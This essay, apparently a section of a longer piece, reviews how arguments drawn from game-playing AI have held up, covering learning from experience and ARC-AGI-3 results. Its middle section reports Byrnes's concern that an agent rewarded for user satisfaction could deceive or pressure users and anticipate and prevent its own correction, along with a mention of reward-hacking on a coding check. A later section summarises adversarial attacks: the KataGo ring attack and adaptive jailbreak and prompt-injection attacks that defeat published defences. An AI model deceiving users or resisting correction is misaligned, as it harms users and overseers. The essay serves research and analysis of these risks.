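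Game agents become less human in their methods as they improve. AlphaGo Zero, for example, predicted professionals' moves less accurately than a weaker network trained on human games. Cursor's Composer 2 changed in a similar but milder way during RL, when it began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor added rewards to discourage these habits, alongside others for coding style and communication. This worked because the habits were visible and harmless. Even when RL has a large share of training compute, the task reward isn't the only influence on the model, because developers keep adding human preferences through extra rewards, much as OpenAI Five's designers did with their detailed scoring for Dota 2.

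### Learning without human data

Some researchers want AI systems to rely much less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, argue that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They want agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world instead of human judgements of each answer. A health assistant, for example, might get its reward from its user's heart rate and sleep. Silver later founded the company Ineffable Intelligence to pursue this approach, and Oak Lab is also trying to do without human data.

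Silver and Sutton's examples don't start from scratch as fully as AlphaGo Zero did. One is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more through RL. It also had a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof. An agent learning office work from scratch would have neither human examples nor a reliable checker, and it would probably earn no reward for a very long time, for the same reasons that the ten-choice task was hopeless.

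The limit in Ord's information argument applies to learning from reward alone, so it is a smaller obstacle for Silver and Sutton than it first appears. They want agents to build a model of the world by predicting what will happen after each action. Such an agent learns something from every observation, as a language model does from every token, and isn't limited to one bit at the end of an episode.

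Cursor already trains a commercial product, Composer, through something like learning from experience. It deploys versions of the model, uses real users' responses as a reward, and releases an improved version several times a day. Composer still starts from a pretrained model, but in this part of its training it acts on the files of people at work rather than in a closed simulator.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to Silver and Sutton's essay soon after it came out. He argued that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make such an agent care about people, and that the rewards they suggest would not do so. An agent that earns reward when users report being satisfied can earn more by deceiving or pressuring them. Silver and Sutton had proposed correcting the reward as people notice problems, but Byrnes worried that an agent capable of planning would anticipate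 the correction and have a reason to prevent it.

Correction works well for failures like the boat that circled for points, which did not know anyone was watching. It is much less reliable against an agent that understands its overseers, and an agent with long experience in the world would eventually learn about them. Correction is also less reliable for pretrained models, but they start with a strong tendency to do most tasks in the ordinary, honest way, which kept cheating rare in the worked example with a coding check. An agent trained without human data would lack that tendency, so its behaviour would depend far more on whether its designers had specified the reward correctly.

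## How arguments drawn from game agents have fared

People drew large conclusions from game-playing programs before Silver and Sutton did. Between 2016 and 2019, sceptics used Atari and Go programs to argue that deep learning was far from human intelligence, while others saw AlphaGo Zero as a sign that AI might improve alarmingly fast. Both sides' arguments implied predictions about later systems, and most of those predictions can now be checked.

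### What the sceptics concluded

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues compared people with DQN, DeepMind's early Atari agent. They concentrated on Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DQN trained on each game for 924 hours of play, about 500 times as long as the human tester practised, and still scored less than a tenth as much as the tester on Frostbite. Their argument was roughly this:

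1. People can play a new game fairly well after a few hours of practice or less, but DQN needed hundreds of hours.
2. People can immediately switch to a different goal in the same game, such as getting the lowest possible score or only just beating a friend. DQN would have to train again.
3. So DQN had not learned what people learn. To match them, a system would need models of objects, causes and other agents that it could reuse for new goals.

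Kansky and colleagues showed in *Schema Networks* (2017) that a small change to a game could make a trained agent fail. They used A3C, a standard deep RL algorithm, to train agents on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. When they altered the game, for instance by raising the paddle slightly or adding an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen, the agents' scores collapsed. The researchers' own system, which learned rules about how objects affect each other, kept most of its skill. It received information about the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, but A3C did badly even when it also received that information.

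The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this result in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). DeepMind's Breakout agent was famous for digging a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounced behind them. Marcus argued that the agent had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had only learned what to do in particular situations. He also argued that deep learning needs enormous amounts of data and that its skills fail when the task changes a little. He concluded that it would not reach general intelligence unless researchers combined it with other methods, including symbol manipulation.

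In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet pointed out that designers can raise a program's score on any fixed game by building in knowledge or giving it more practice, so a high score partly measures what the designers supplied. OpenAI Five, for example, had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2. Chollet concluded that we should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its designers have seen.

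Another sceptical argument, common in debates about AI risk, is that success at games shows little about whether dangerous general AI is near. Games have exact rules, a clear score and a simulator that can run millions of times without harming anyone, and most of the real world has none of these.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He and the economist Robin Hanson had long debated whether one AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson expected slower progress, because he thought AI would depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky gave three reasons for thinking that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side:

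1. It discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and became stronger than its predecessors.
2. One laboratory built it with a simple design and no parts from other companies, and it became superhuman in three days.
3. Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing them in two years, without any AI improving itself.

He said, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and concluded that human knowledge and a large economy of suppliers were weaker obstacles to fast, broad gains than Hanson supposed.

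Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. He expected his opponents to retreat to the view that the real world is full of facts that are hard to discover, and that AI could not quickly absorb what people already know about them. He asked them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting linear regressions, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that because most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, finding one more good tool was weak evidence that some final tool would let one team overtake everyone else. He suggested that a better test would be how complex the broadest and strongest systems turned out to be.

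A comment on another of his posts, on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a case that fits his view. A program had recently beaten the human champion of the board game Arimaa, after gaining about 400 Elo points over the previous year. A couple of changes added around 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many others added less.

### ARC-AGI-3

The most direct test of these arguments so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple video games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

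The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. To make sure the games differed, they checked whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. They published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores

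(*h* / *a*)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total. All actions count, including those spent exploring, but thinking between actions doesn't.

These rules explain why the first scores were so low. A model that finished only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would earn one fifteenth of the game's points, or 6.7%. The best score at launch, 0.50%, is what a model would average if it did this in one game out of 13 and scored zero in the others.

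| 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Between March and July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first row comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper, which also changed the human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores originally published in March, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The figure for GPT-5.5 is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test Opus 5 at only one of its reasoning settings.

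The foundation states that "humans can solve 100% of the environments", but a typical person would not score 100%. Ten people tried each game, and a game could be included if at least two of them finished it.

### The dispute over harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. The foundation bars harnesses designed for its games from the official ranking because it wants to measure the model, not its engineers' ingenuity. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness into which the foundation put as much human knowledge as it could.

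OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official setup handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The setup also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

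Chollet mostly accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he called general settings fair if every customer can use them and the company reports them clearly, but still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. The amount of reasoning greatly affected scores with the Standard harness, which ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but had little effect with the Provider Adapter harness, where the lowest score was 96.7%.

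Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison, and says the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that Claude Opus 5 used to clear every level.

The 62.7% is better for comparing models, since every model faced the same conditions, but the 99.9% is more relevant to whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience. The adapter only lets Astra remember its own reasoning, as human players can, and gives it no knowledge of the games. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Before launch, the foundation predicted that even AI systems able to solve the games would need many more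 actions than people.

People still learned the games for much less money. Astra's Standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game for 55 games, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for finishing.

It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were. Opus 5 and Astra came out months after the format became public, so their developers could have trained them on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes developers did something like this, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3 once used those benchmarks' colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

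The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined its rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness says this pattern fits training on similar games. It also fits Ord's expectation that heavy RL would bring narrower gains. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what Opus 5 trained on, and no comparable test of Astra has appeared.

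### Beating a superhuman Go program

While language models were getting better at unfamiliar games, researchers found a serious weakness in programs that had mastered Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading Go program that learned mainly by self-play. The attacker searched ahead using KataGo's own network to predict the replies, and it won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

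The attacker plays Go badly, and human amateurs can beat it. In its main attack, it lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without computer help. It also worked, though less reliably, on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

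The likely cause is that reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that is sampled. KataGo trained mostly against copies of itself, which rarely spend dozens of moves building such a ring, so training seldom corrected its evaluation of these positions. It was superhuman on average because it had trained on the positions that good players reach.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences. They trained KataGo on positions containing the ring, alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defended version. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

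Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Most of their developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

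*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) reports that adding an irrelevant remark about how much cats sleep to a mathematics problem more than doubled a reasoning model's chance of getting it wrong. This resembles what happened to the Breakout agents when the game was altered, because in both cases the change had no bearing on the solution. Newer models may resist this trick.

Language models' abilities also remain uneven. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, yet the model scored 7.8% on puzzle games that people finish in minutes. The settings explain part of that gap, but the model's score in Craftax also depended heavily on the format. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 played Super Mario Land badly. TNW cites independent tests in which Astra did better than its predecessor on long office tasks but worse on banking support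 and scientific programming.

### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning agents need far more practice at a new game than people do (Lake and colleagues; Marcus) | Overturned for pretrained models | Astra's action counts on ARC-AGI-3 |
| They can't take on a new goal without retraining (Lake and colleagues) | Overturned | XLand agents and language models read their goal as input |
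| Their skills fail after small changes (Kansky and colleagues; Marcus) | Surviving | The ring attack, and adapted attacks on language models |
| A high score may only reflect how much practice the designers supplied (Chollet) | Surviving | Probable training on tasks like those in the earlier ARC benchmarks |
| Deep learning won't reach general intelligence without other methods (Marcus) | Untested | No agreed test of general intelligence |
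| Success at games says little about dangerous general AI | Surviving, for programs trained only on games | Their skills don't extend to the outside world |
| Ability can rise very fast without AI improving itself (Yudkowsky) | Surviving | ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September 2026 |
| Accumulated human knowledge matters little (Yudkowsky) | Overturned outside closed games | StarCraft, Diplomacy and pretraining on text |
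| One system could overtake the rest of the world (Yudkowsky) | Untested | No system has come close to doing so |
| Simple general tools won't be enough for broad ability (Hanson) | Weakened, but untested at the level he meant | Pretraining gave one network a very broad range of skills |

Astra's action counts leave out everything it learned before the test, which is an objection to the grade for practice. But Lake and colleagues' comparison also left out the years of experience that a human player brings to Frostbite. Networks trained from scratch have improved as well. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress, discussed EfficientZero, a program reported to match typical human scores across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, refuted Christiano's view. A couple of weeks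 earlier, Yudkowsky had noted a different result as slight evidence for Christiano's view.

The closed-world argument is true of AlphaGo Zero, but it was falsely reassuring about AI in general. It depended on clear rewards staying inside games, but developers now use automatic checks to reward pretrained models for useful work. The agents behind the 2026 break-ins were trained this way. The argument still applies to ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation points out that its games are deterministic, have fixed goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

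Yudkowsky and Hanson were each right about something the other had underrated. The assumption that Yudkowsky asked his opponents to write down has failed, since a network can now absorb a large part of what people have written in a single pretraining run. He later acknowledged that deep learning had generalised earlier and faster than he had argued to Hanson. But pretrained networks became general by learning from human knowledge, and he had taken AlphaGo Zero as evidence that such knowledge was of little value. Their breadth came largely from one simple method, however, which fits his view of AI better than Hanson's.

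So far, the evidence on whether a single system will dominate leans towards Hanson. In six months, the lead on ARC-AGI-3 went from Anthropic to OpenAI, back to Anthropic and then to OpenAI again. But one benchmark is a poor measure of the whole economy, and Yudkowsky's main argument was about AI that improves itself, which AlphaGo Zero never did.

### What Marcus, Chollet and LeCun say now

Marcus has not changed his conclusion. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September 2026 that he disputed that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

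Chollet's foundation also declines to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". But its assessment has shifted since April, when it argued in a paper that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on how much a model already knows about a subject and on having an exact way to check answers. In September it described Astra as a step change that had met the standard of learning how unfamiliar games work and achieving goals without instructions. OpenAI quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

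In response to AlphaGo's victory in 2016, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, compared intelligence to a cake. Learning without labels or rewards was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was only the cherry. Language models were later trained in much the same way, with a great deal of prediction first and a little reinforcement learning afterwards, although the share of reinforcement learning has since grown.

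LeCun doesn't regard this as a success for his view, because he thinks predicting text is the wrong kind of learning. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle that disagreement, because its games take place on a small grid of coloured cells.
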